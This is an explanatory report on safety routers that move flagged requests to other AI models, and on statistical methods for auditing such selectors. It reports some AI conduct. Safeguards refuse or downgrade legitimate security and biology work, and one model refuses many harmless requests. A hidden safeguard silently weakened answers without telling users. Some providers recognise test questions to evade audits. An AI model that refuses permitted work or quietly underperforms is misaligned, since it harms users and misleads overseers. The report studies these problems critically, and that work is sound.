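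## Using a router to send sensitive requests to a safer model

When a classifier flags a message, some companies route it to a model they consider safer for that subject. OpenAI has done this in ChatGPT for people in distress, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done it for requests about hacking or biology. The safer model for people in distress is one that responds better to them, while for hacking and biology it is usually a less capable model, which gives a malicious user less help.

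### ChatGPT's safety routing in 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its *Model Release Notes* described GPT-5 as a single auto-switching system. A router chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The Decoder reported that some users found the switching opaque and unreliable, and OpenAI soon let them choose a mode manually.

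On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a second use for the router, which would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and had better resisted attempts to manipulate them.

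Later that month, users complained about unexpected answers from GPT-4o, an older model that many of them preferred. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI had started testing safety routing (statement reproduced in full in Willison, 2025). The system switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Turley said the switch applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. The Decoder described a user's technical review in which the router often sent harmless emotional or personal prompts, as well as questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness, to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". The article gives no rate for these switches.

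In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield reported that paying users objected to losing the model they had chosen. They could not turn off the switching and often could not tell when it had happened. According to The Decoder, neurodivergent users and people under stress, who had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or manage daily life, also complained that they now got overly cautious replies to neutral statements. A distress classifier is probably more likely to flag such users by mistake, because they write about their feelings more often.

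On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, and said the model now handled these messages as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. After this change, safety routing mattered mainly for people who had chosen an older model such as GPT-4o.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, to the reasoning model. In a note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI said the change was "to maximise choice". OpenAI also said these users preferred the standard chat, according to The Decoder, citing WIRED. A person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced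 the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning models also cost more to run, and the router had raised their use among free users from under 1% to 7%.

The Decoder points out that the removal also ended a safety feature. OpenAI responded that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. In OpenAI's published results, the model matched or beat reasoning models on most of them, including those for mental health and emotional reliance. If the October rule still applied, ChatGPT was already sending free users' distress messages to the Instant model, so the removal may have changed little for them.

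### How ChatGPT has handled distress since then

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and more of its published work has since focused on the models themselves. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take earlier signs of distress into account when a request looks ordinary on its own. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

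In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model still fails.

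As of December 2026, it is unclear whether ChatGPT still sends distress messages to a different model. In September, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for its Plus and Pro subscribers too, but wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT could "still switch automatically for safety purposes". It did not say there what would cause a switch or which model would answer. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* contained a similar sentence in October, but OpenAI had removed it by November without giving a reason.

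### Requests about hacking and biology

OpenAI has changed its approach to flagged cybersecurity requests several times. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handled them in April. When a classifier flagged a request, Codex sent it to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills, and told the user. After repeated flags, Codex could reroute all requests from that account.

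With GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead runs an extra automated check on flagged cybersecurity and biology requests. The user can wait for the result or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. If the check finds the answer unsafe, the user gets no answer. After several flags in a short time, OpenAI may check every request from the account, including unrelated ones.

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic automatically switches to the less capable Opus 5 to answer it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms but did not want to delay the release by weeks or months to refine the classifier.

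In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. It also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use requests, which could serve either research or an attack. If these results hold, most of the earlier biology-related switches were for requests that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer.

A precaution against biological weapons could have switched the warfarin question to Opus 5, which is less capable and might have given the person less accurate advice about their medicine. Anthropic says the update should greatly reduce switches on everyday health questions.

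The table compares these systems. The Claude entries come from the Fable 5 announcement and two Anthropic help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| System | What happens to a flagged request | What the user learns | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, distress, September 2025 | A reasoning model or GPT-5 answers | The model's name, if the user asks | One message |
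| Codex, hacking, April 2026 | GPT-5.2 answers | A notice | One request, or the whole account after repeated flags |
| Codex with GPT-5.6, hacking and biology | An extra check; the user may retry with Luna | A notice | One request, or temporarily the whole account |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 answers on biology, Opus 4.8 on hacking | A notice and a label on the answer | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
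| Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 answers on biology, Opus 4.8 on hacking | A notice and a label on the answer | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |

Anthropic does not list distress among the reasons for switching.

Both companies acknowledge that they flag legitimate work. OpenAI warned that security professionals might be affected while it adjusted its classifiers, and Anthropic tells users to expect frequent switching on routine cybersecurity tasks. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists defensive tasks that have triggered OpenAI's classifier, such as assessing a known flaw in a software component. In one of OpenAI's own examples, the default version of GPT-5.5 blocks a request to test whether a fix for a published flaw works. Neither company says what share of its flags are mistakes.

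### Why most rerouted messages can be mistakes

An invented example shows why a seemingly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose that one message in 1,000 shows acute distress. The classifier catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, the numbers are:

| | Acute distress | No acute distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
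| Rerouted | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not rerouted | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

About 91% of the rerouted messages are mistakes. In general, the share of mistakes is

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp)

where p is the share of messages that show distress, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. For half of the rerouted messages to be correct in this example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary message in 1,050, instead of one in 100.

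The invented rate of distress is close to OpenAI's estimates. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% suggest psychosis or mania. If the same classifier looked only for suicidal messages, about 95% of its flags would be mistakes, rising to 99% if it looked only for psychosis and mania. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones, but doesn't publish the system's error rates.

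The harm from these mistakes depends on what happens to the rerouted messages. If the safer model is just as good at ordinary questions, the user may lose only a little time. A biologist whose request goes to a less capable model may be unable to finish the task. A mistake is more serious still if it leads to another person being contacted. ChatGPT lets adults name a trusted contact whom it may notify if they seem at risk of suicide. At OpenAI, both automated systems and trained reviewers assess these cases, which should prevent many false alarms from reaching the contact.

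### Switching for one message or for the whole conversation

Switching to the safer model for only the flagged message limits the effect of a false alarm. If one flag moved the whole conversation there, the invented classifier would wrongly move about 18% of ordinary 20-message conversations, assuming its errors are independent.

But a distressed person's next message may look harmless, like the painkiller order in a long agent session. If they write "never mind, what time does the pharmacy close?", the router could return them to the ordinary model. The change in style between models may also unsettle someone who needs steady support.

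A reasonable compromise is to keep the conversation on the safer model for a limited number of messages after a flag, and longer if new signs of distress appear. Letting the classifier read earlier messages also helps, but it can introduce new errors. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a switch. If a user switches back to Fable 5, the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

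### Telling the user

When a router switches models, a notice lets users judge the answer with the right model in mind, report a mistake or rephrase the request. Without one, they may think the model they chose has become worse. The notice needs a short explanation as well as a label. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user saw a label on the answers but could not tell whether ChatGPT had switched models or labelled the answers wrongly.

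Willison describes an outcry among users over a hidden safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5. The policy appeared in the model's system card, the document that reports its tests and safeguards. If the system detected a request about developing advanced language models, it would make the answer less effective without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and replaced this with a visible switch to another model.

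Disclosure has drawbacks too. An attacker who sees a notice learns that the classifier flagged the request, which makes it easier to find wording that gets through. A message such as "you seem to be in crisis" would be wrong about nine times out of ten in the invented example, and could hurt someone even when it was right. The system can avoid this by naming the model and saying that it handles sensitive topics, without claiming anything about the user. Similarly, OpenAI says that seeing one of its cybersecurity or biology notices does not mean it has found a violation of its rules.

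Users also need a way to respond when a router makes a mistake. On Claude, they can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit it or send it to a less capable model, but can't bypass the safeguard. In contrast, when paying ChatGPT users complained in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that they were getting answers from a weaker model, OpenAI replied that it may limit access based on "account activity" and could not give details. OpenAI did not say whether sensitive content was involved, so users could not know what to change.

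### When the classifier or the safer model fails

The ordinary model answers the messages that the classifier misses, 50 per million in the invented example. These are probably the most indirect messages, and the ordinary model may misread them too, so its minimum safety standard should include recognising distress and offering help.

The safer model can also refuse or fail. If Opus blocks a request that Fable 5 has passed to it, the user has to edit the message and try again. That may be acceptable for a question about molecular design, but a person in crisis should always get a reply. A system that handles messages from people in distress needs a prepared reply with crisis contacts to send when no model gives a suitable answer. It could also send this reply if the classifier stops working, or let the default model answer if that model is good enough.

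Developers who build on Claude through its API have to set up the switch to another model themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns a stop reason instead of another model's answer, and the response still carries the standard HTTP success code. An application that checks only that code could treat the refusal as a normal answer and show its user a blank or unfinished reply.

### Routing or a better default model

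OpenAI justified removing the router partly by saying that the default model now handled sensitive messages well enough. To see when that argument holds, suppose that in the invented example the ordinary model answers 20% of distress messages badly and the safer model answers 5% badly.

| Approach | Bad answers to 1,000 distress messages | Ordinary messages rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model only | 200 | 0 |
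| Router with the safer model | About 58 | 9,990 |
| Ordinary model improved to match the safer one | 50 | 0 |

The router removes most of the bad answers, but improving the ordinary model removes slightly more and causes no false alarms. Once the two models are equally good, routing distress messages has no benefit. If the ordinary model improved only to a 10% failure rate, it would give 100 bad answers, and the router would still be worth having.

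OpenAI's own tests suggest that the October 2025 update greatly improved the default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of answers that did not break its content rules in deliberately difficult cases:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
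| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Language models graded these answers. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its earlier models had handled poorly, so the scores don't measure how often the model failed in ordinary use. The addendum also compares only two versions of the fast model, so it doesn't test the claim that the new version was as good as the reasoning model.

Clinicians who judged more than 1,800 answers to serious mental health conversations found a smaller but substantial improvement. The updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the category. This is the best published evidence that moving distressed users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 made them safer. However, the clinicians often disagreed about what a good answer was, agreeing with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

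Retraining a model can also affect its other answers. On a test of short factual questions, the updated model's hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. A router leaves the ordinary model unchanged, and a company can introduce one while it works on a better model. A router can also protect users who choose an older model that the company no longer improves. OpenAI's safety routing served both purposes for a short time, but the case for it weakened once the default model improved and GPT-4o was gone.

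In biology and hacking, improving the default model does not solve the problem, because a more capable model can give an attacker more help if its refusals fail. Sending flagged requests to a less capable model limits that help, but it also gives legitimate users worse answers. Both companies run programmes that give verified professionals fuller access, which reduces this drawback for them without weakening the safeguard for everyone else.

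For messages from users in distress, a system's owner should improve the default model first and add a router only if tests show that another model still does clearly better. Routers built for safety often add little over one well-chosen model, so the tests should compare the routed system, including its classifier's mistakes, with the best single model available on the same messages.

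## Auditing a selector

A test of the whole system shows how often users get unsafe answers. It doesn't show whether the selector caused them, because that depends on which other answers it could have chosen. An audit therefore examines the full pool. It has six steps:

1. List every point at which the system chooses an answer or a model.
2. Log the whole pool for each request with its scores, not only the winner.
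3. Label the losing answers for safety as well as the winning ones.
4. Compare the selector with a random pick and with a perfect selector.
5. Repeat the comparison for each type of request and for growing n.
6. Run the audit again after any change to the pool, the filter or the scorer.

### Recording what the selector could have chosen

A system may make choices at more points than its owner realises. A router may pick the model, a rule may return a prepared reply, a filter may remove candidates, and a fallback may take over when no candidate passes. In the 2017 version of Alana, a priority list determined many replies before the ranker ran, so an audit of the ranker alone would have missed them. For each component that makes a choice, the auditor should note what it reads, what score it maximises and what happens when it fails.

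The log should hold every answer the system drew, including those the filter rejected, with the filter's estimate and the ranker's score for each. The owner can then test a different filter on the same answers. The log should also record settings such as n and the filter threshold, and the model and version that wrote each answer. Because the log contains harmful text and users' private questions, the owner should restrict who can read it.

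Test results that don't show which model handled each task can mislead readers about a model's performance. Saxton's blog post *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (2026) describes a debugging test on which Claude Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 in July. A new safety classifier had sent nine of the twelve tasks in that run to a different model, and the test scored each of those nine as zero. People who saw only the total concluded that Fable 5 had become worse.

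A router's live log holds one answer per request, from the model the router chose. To find out what the other models would have answered, the auditor can run every model in the pool on a random sample of requests, preferably several times per request.

### A worked example

Suppose the owner of a system whose selector is a ranker tests it on 2,000 prompts, and 16 answers to each prompt pass the safety filter. Reviewers label all 32,000 answers without knowing which ones the ranker chose, and they find that 640 (2.0%) are unsafe. The ranker serves an unsafe answer on 90 prompts. On six prompts, all 16 answers are unsafe.

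| Who chooses | Prompts with an unsafe answer served | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 6 | 0.3% |
| Random pick | 40 on average | 2.0% |
| The system's ranker | 90 | 4.5% |

The amplification is

4.5% / 2.0% = 2.25

so the ranker serves unsafe answers more than twice as often as a random pick would. A value of 1 would mean that the ranking has no effect on safety, and a value below 1 that it helps. With 16 answers per prompt, the highest possible value is 16.

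No selector could have avoided the six failures on prompts where every answer was unsafe. On the other 84 prompts, the ranker chose an unsafe answer when a safe one was available. These failures are due to the selector and make up 4.2 of the 4.5 percentage points. A random pick would have made 34 such mistakes on average, so using one instead of the ranker would prevent about 50 failures. A perfect ranking would prevent all 84.

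The 95% interval for the ranker's rate is

4.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.045 × 0.955 / 2,000)

or about 3.6% to 5.4%. For the amplification, the auditor can redraw 2,000 prompts at random from the original set, with repeats, recalculate the ratio, and do this thousands of times to see how much it varies. It is important to redraw whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be unsafe together. In this example, six prompts supply 96 of the 640 unsafe answers. Treating the 32,000 answers as independent would make the 2.0% look more certain than it is.

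Labelling all 32,000 answers is expensive, but the main results need at most 5,350 labels. Reviewers can label the 2,000 winners and one randomly chosen answer per prompt. The random answers estimate the 2.0% to within about 0.6 points. To find the prompts where every answer is unsafe, reviewers need to read the other 15 answers only for the 90 prompts with an unsafe winner, since a safe winner shows that at least one answer is safe.

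### What zero failures would mean

If the ranker had served no unsafe answers on the 2,000 prompts, its true rate could still be about 0.15%. With that rate, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − 0.0015)^2,000

or about 5%. A system that handles a million similar requests a day could then give 1,500 unsafe answers daily. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Neither figure says anything about kinds of request that the test left out.

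Losing answers are most useful to an audit when the winning answers look safe. If an unsafe answer came second on 40 prompts, a small change to the scorer could put those answers first. An audit that recorded only winners would find no unsafe answers whether there were 40 such prompts or none.

### Results by type of request and by n

An overall rate can hide a subject on which the selector does badly. The invented audit might break down as follows.

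| Type of request | Prompts | Unsafe answers in the pool | Unsafe answers served | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 1,500 | 0.8% | 9 (0.6%) | 0.75 |
| Medicines | 300 | 5.0% | 63 (21%) | 4.2 |
| Hostile requests | 200 | 6.5% | 18 (9.0%) | 1.4 |

Most of the failures come from questions about medicines, where the ranker may favour answers that give a confident dose. On everyday questions the ranker seems to help a little. It failed on nine prompts and a random pick would have failed on 12, but a difference this small could be chance. The overall failure rate of 4.5% also depends on the mix of prompts, and the live system's rate will be higher if questions about medicines are more common in real use than in the test.

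An auditor who compares many categories will find some that look bad by chance. Among 20 categories with no real difference, about one will fall outside a 95% interval. Testing the selector on new prompts from a suspicious category can show whether the problem is real.

The auditor doesn't have to run the system again for each n. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers per prompt once, put them in 100 random orders and read off the results for each n from the first answers in each order. For a ranker, the auditor can also calculate the average over all possible orders. If a prompt has 16 logged answers and the system had drawn only m of them, the answer with the j-th highest score would win with probability

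C(16 − j, m − 1) / C(16, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the unsafe answers gives the expected rate at m.

| Rank of the only unsafe answer | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 8 | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Second | 6% | 20% | 27% | 0% |

In the second row, the system is safe at the n the owner tested, but it would serve the unsafe answer about a quarter of the time if someone halved n to save money. The curve for the whole audit starts at 2.0% for m = 1 and ends at 4.5% for m = 16. If it is still rising at 16, a larger n will probably push it higher, but 16 logged answers can't show by how much. If the system filters its answers, this calculation should start from all the logged draws and apply the filter to each smaller set, because n counts all draws, not just those that pass the filter.

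### The ceiling set by shared failures

The six prompts on which every answer was unsafe set a limit for any selector that must return one of the answers. Chen's ceiling for accuracy, 1 − β, is the same kind of limit, with β standing for the share of requests that every model in the pool gets wrong. The most that selection can add to the best single model is

share of requests the best model gets wrong − β

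because on the remaining requests there is nothing right to select.

| Test | Models | All wrong | β (95% interval) | Best single model | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions | 15 | 16 of 480 | 3.3% (1.9–5.4%) | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| Harder exam questions | 15 | 6 of 200 | 3.0% (1.1–6.4%) | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |

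Even with 67 models from 21 providers, some problems defeated every one. The intervals are wide because β rests on a handful of questions.

Developers often judge a pool of models by how strongly each pair's errors correlate, hoping that a low correlation means one model will be right when another is wrong. Chen proves that these correlations don't determine β in pools of three or more models. The table shows why with two invented pools, each containing models A, B and C, and lists which models get each request wrong.

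| Request | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, every model is wrong on two of the four requests, and every pair is wrong together on exactly one, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But a perfect selector would be right on all four requests with the first pool and on only three with the second.

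Models in real pools fail together more often than pairwise figures suggest. A standard statistical model based on the correlations among the 67 models predicted that all of them would fail on about 2.1% of the mathematics problems, but the measured rate was about 2.5 times as high. The underestimate did not occur for pairs, and it grew with the size of the pool. Chen attributes it to problems that are hard for every model. An auditor should therefore count shared failures directly.

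The format of the test also affects the results. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%). Users rarely give a chatbot four options, so an audit should use open questions like the ones they ask.

Chen also trained or prompted four routers to measure how much of the possible gain they could reach. The simplest was right on 90.6% of held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. That difference is 9% of the possible gain, with an interval from −67% to 50%. Two stronger routers did worse than the best single model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, saw each question with a summary of every model's strengths and chose the best single model every time. Chen tested the routers only on the 15-model pool, so the 67-model results show the possible gain but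 not how much of it a router could reach.

These experiments measured correct answers, so applying the ceiling to safety is an extension. The numbers don't carry over, because one refusal is enough to prevent a shared failure. Bhatti and Vaddina report that, on a set of harmful requests, a perfect selector would have returned a harmful answer 15.7% of the time with two models, 9.1% with three, 2.9% with five and never with 44. The result for 44 models is less encouraging than it looks, because some model in a pool that large nearly always refuses, and that model may also refuse many harmless requests.

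### Why a perfect selector flatters a router's chances

A perfect selector reads all the answers before it picks one, which a ranker can do but a router can't. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) therefore compares the perfect selector's success rate with a fairer limit for routers, the best rate a router could reach by committing to one model in advance.

The lowest possible failure rate can be much lower for a selector that sees the answers than for a router that picks a model before seeing any. Suppose two models each give an unsafe answer to a certain request 10% of the time, independently. A perfect selector that sees both answers fails only when both are unsafe, which happens 1% of the time. A router fails 10% of the time whichever model it picks. With five such models, the perfect selector's rate falls to 0.001%, while the router's stays at 10%. If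 an auditor has only one stored answer per model, a model that happened to answer safely can look safer than the others. With several answers from each model to the same request, the auditor can estimate each model's failure rate and judge the router against the lowest of these, which is a fairer limit.

*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes a test that uses stored answers to check how much of a perfect selector's lead could come from sampling noise. For models given only light further training, noise reproduced much of the lead, and no selection rule clearly beat a single model. More intensive training on different datasets created specialists, but routers gained only at the score thresholds where the specialists' results differed.

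Better routing methods have not closed the gap between routers and a perfect selector either. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 methods on five benchmarks and finds that many reach about the same accuracy, far below a perfect selector's. More training data and larger text encoders helped only modestly, since the router still had to predict each model's success from the request alone. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) finds that a perfect selector would beat the best fixed model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points on four benchmarks. The strongest router that read only the prompt recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gain.

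### Choosing the best fixed model fairly

Because a perfect selector can't be achieved, a router's owner needs to know whether the router beats the best fixed model. That comparison depends on how the auditor finds the best model. Suppose ten models each give harmful answers to 5% of requests, and the auditor tests them on 100 requests. The model with the fewest harmful answers will give only about two on average. If the auditor uses that score as the baseline, the router has to beat a lucky result, since the same model would average five harmful answers on another 100 requests.

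For a fair baseline, the auditor chooses the best fixed model on one set of requests and measures it on another, just as a developer tunes a router on one set and tests it on another. A hindsight baseline picks the fixed model on the test requests. Shihab and colleagues prove that this choice favours the fixed model and derive confidence intervals that account for the bias. Bhatti and Vaddina measure how large the effect is for harm.

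One study used HELM Safety, a public collection of 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. When the study split the requests at random, the best single model chosen using the test results looked 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points less harmful than the one chosen without them. When it held out whole categories for testing, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points. The safest model on requests about violence, for example, may not be the safest on requests about copyright.

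The next table gives the average rate of harmful answers on held-out categories. It comes from a separate run of the experiment, so the difference for two models is 4.3 points instead of 4.5.

| Models in the pool | Best fixed model, hindsight | Router | Best fixed model, honest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

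The router does worse than the hindsight baseline at every pool size. It does slightly better than the honest baseline on average, but the median difference is zero. In 82% to 91% of cases, the router sent every held-out request to the same model that the honest baseline had chosen. Almost all of its average lead came from sometimes settling on a better fixed model, not from matching models to requests, so an owner could get most of that benefit without a router.

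When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, the router beat even the hindsight baseline, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. A safety router can therefore be worthwhile if future requests resemble those it learned from. The results on held-out categories are a better guide for an owner who expects new kinds of misuse.

Their analysis splits the advantage of hindsight into two parts. One is luck on the test requests, which for k models and n requests is on average at most

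√(log k / 2n)

With five models and 2,000 requests, this limit is 2.0 percentage points, and more test requests lower it. The other part arises when the honest choice really is the wrong model for the new requests. More data on familiar categories reduces this part only up to a point, because it can't show which model is safest on an unfamiliar category.

The effect of holding out categories varied greatly between datasets. On AIR-Bench, with 87 models and 5,694 prompts, the advantage from hindsight was only 0.5 points for pools of two, compared with 0.02 under random splits. On HELM, much of the effect came from the copyright category. Without it, the difference between held-out and random splits for two models fell from 4.1 points to 1.1. The 4.5 to 11.3 points therefore show that the effect can be large, but they can't be used to correct results from other datasets.

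An auditor can follow the same rules for any selector:

- Before testing, name the categories to hold out, such as all questions about medicines.
- Choose the baseline, n, the filter threshold and any weights without using those categories.
- Report the hindsight result separately, as a reference.
- Publish the result for every request and its category, so that others can repeat the comparison.

The rule about settings matters as much as the rule about baselines. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned their router on the test data, it appeared to win at every pool size.

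The comparison also has to include harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused so many of them that it ranked 37th on that measure. An audit that counted only harm would lead to using that model for everything. In the warfarin example, it would also favor a selector that always answers "ask a doctor".

### Errors in the auditor's labels

Large audits usually rely on a classifier or a judge model for labels, and its mistakes affect the results. If it catches a share s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then a true rate p appears as

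measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Take the invented audit again, with a classifier that catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The pool's rate of 2.0% appears as 2.6% and the ranker's 4.5% as 4.6%. Both look plausible, but the amplification falls from 2.25 to about 1.8, because the false alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates. If people have checked enough labels to estimate s and f, the auditor can reverse the effect:

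true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

This correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes equally often on winners and on other answers. The assumption fails most badly when the audit classifier resembles the safety filter. Every unsafe answer in the final pool has got past the filter, so a similar classifier will probably miss it too. If the auditor uses the filter itself with the same threshold, the audit finds no unsafe answers.

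Suppose a similar classifier catches only 20% of the unsafe answers that passed the filter, and raises no false alarms. It finds 18 of the 90 unsafe winners, so the ranker seems to fail on 0.9% of prompts. If the classifier misses unsafe winners and unsafe losers equally often, the measured amplification is still 2.25. But the ranker may favour fluent, confident answers, which may also be the hardest to recognise as unsafe. If the classifier catches 20% of unsafe answers in the whole pool but only 10% of unsafe winners, the measured amplification falls to 1.1, and the ranker appears to add little risk. The audit therefore needs a different kind of classifier from the filter, as in the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, and people to check some of the classifier's labels.

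Two independent judges may disagree about which model is safest. On HELM Safety, the two published judge models agreed on 82.8% of the answers but ranked different models first. They disagreed even more about unnecessary refusals, where their lists of the five best models shared only one. Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. With that rule, the benefit of hindsight was 11.3 points for the full pool of 44 models, but with one of the judges alone it was only 1.2. An audit report should name the judge and show whether the conclusion holds with another one.

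Human checks should cover answers that the classifier passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the classifier called about 1,900 winning answers safe, and reviewers read 300 of them at random and find no mistakes. Up to 1% of the 1,900 could still be unsafe, or about 19 prompts. Reviewers can find more errors for the same effort by concentrating on subjects where mistakes are dangerous and on answers where two classifiers disagree. Reviewers of medical answers also need medical knowledge.

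### Repeating the audit after a change

A full log reduces the work of many repeat audits. If the owner replaces the scorer, the auditor can rescore the stored answers and reuse the labels. A new filter may admit answers that the old one rejected, so reviewers have to label those. Adding or updating a model in the pool requires new answers and labels, even if an updated model keeps the same name.

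Reusing the same prompts also makes it easier to detect an improvement. Suppose a new scorer reduces the failures from 90 to 70 of the 2,000 prompts. If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. With the same prompts, the auditor can count the changes. If the new scorer fixes 35 failures and causes 15 others, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 15 new failures are worth examining, because they may share a subject on which the new scorer is worse.

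If developers adjust the selector after each audit, they will gradually fit it to the audit prompts. The auditor should keep some prompts and categories hidden from the developers, and replace them from time to time.

### What an outsider can test without logs

Customers, researchers and regulators often see only the final answer. They can still measure how often it is unsafe, which is the most important number for the user. They can also reverse-test some of the selector's inputs, for example by rephrasing a question in more emotional or more technical language and checking whether the answer becomes less safe. They can't calculate amplification, because they don't see the answers the selector rejected.

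Several methods can help an outsider detect which model answered. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model that the auditor runs. If the two models are the same, the service's answers should be equally likely to take any rank among the copy's answers. The test can reveal a compressed model or one retrained to be harmful, but the auditor needs a copy of the original.

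*KBF* (2026) describes a method that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, using harmless questions. It needs only access to the official service. In tests on 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few of these self-comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%.

A router may replace the expected model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method that uses the returned text to estimate the share of requests answered by a substitute, provided the auditor already has samples from that substitute. If a router sends 2% of requests to a weaker model, an outside auditor needs about 150 requests to have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, and more to recognise it with confidence. The requests should also cover sensitive subjects,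 since some routers send harmful prompts to weaker models far more often than ordinary prompts.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers dishonest providers that make detection harder by recognising test questions and answering them with the advertised model, or by mixing answers from two models at random. A provider has more trouble recognising test questions that look like ordinary use, and Zhu and colleagues designed their test with this in mind.

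An outsider who knows which models are in the pool and can use each one directly can roughly compare the router with a random pick. They send the same prompts to every model and to the routed service, then compare the service's rate of unsafe answers with the models' average rate and with the safest model's rate. The service may add its own instructions and filters, so the router may not be the cause of any difference. But if the service gives unsafe answers more often than the average model in its pool, that is a good reason to ask the provider for its logs.
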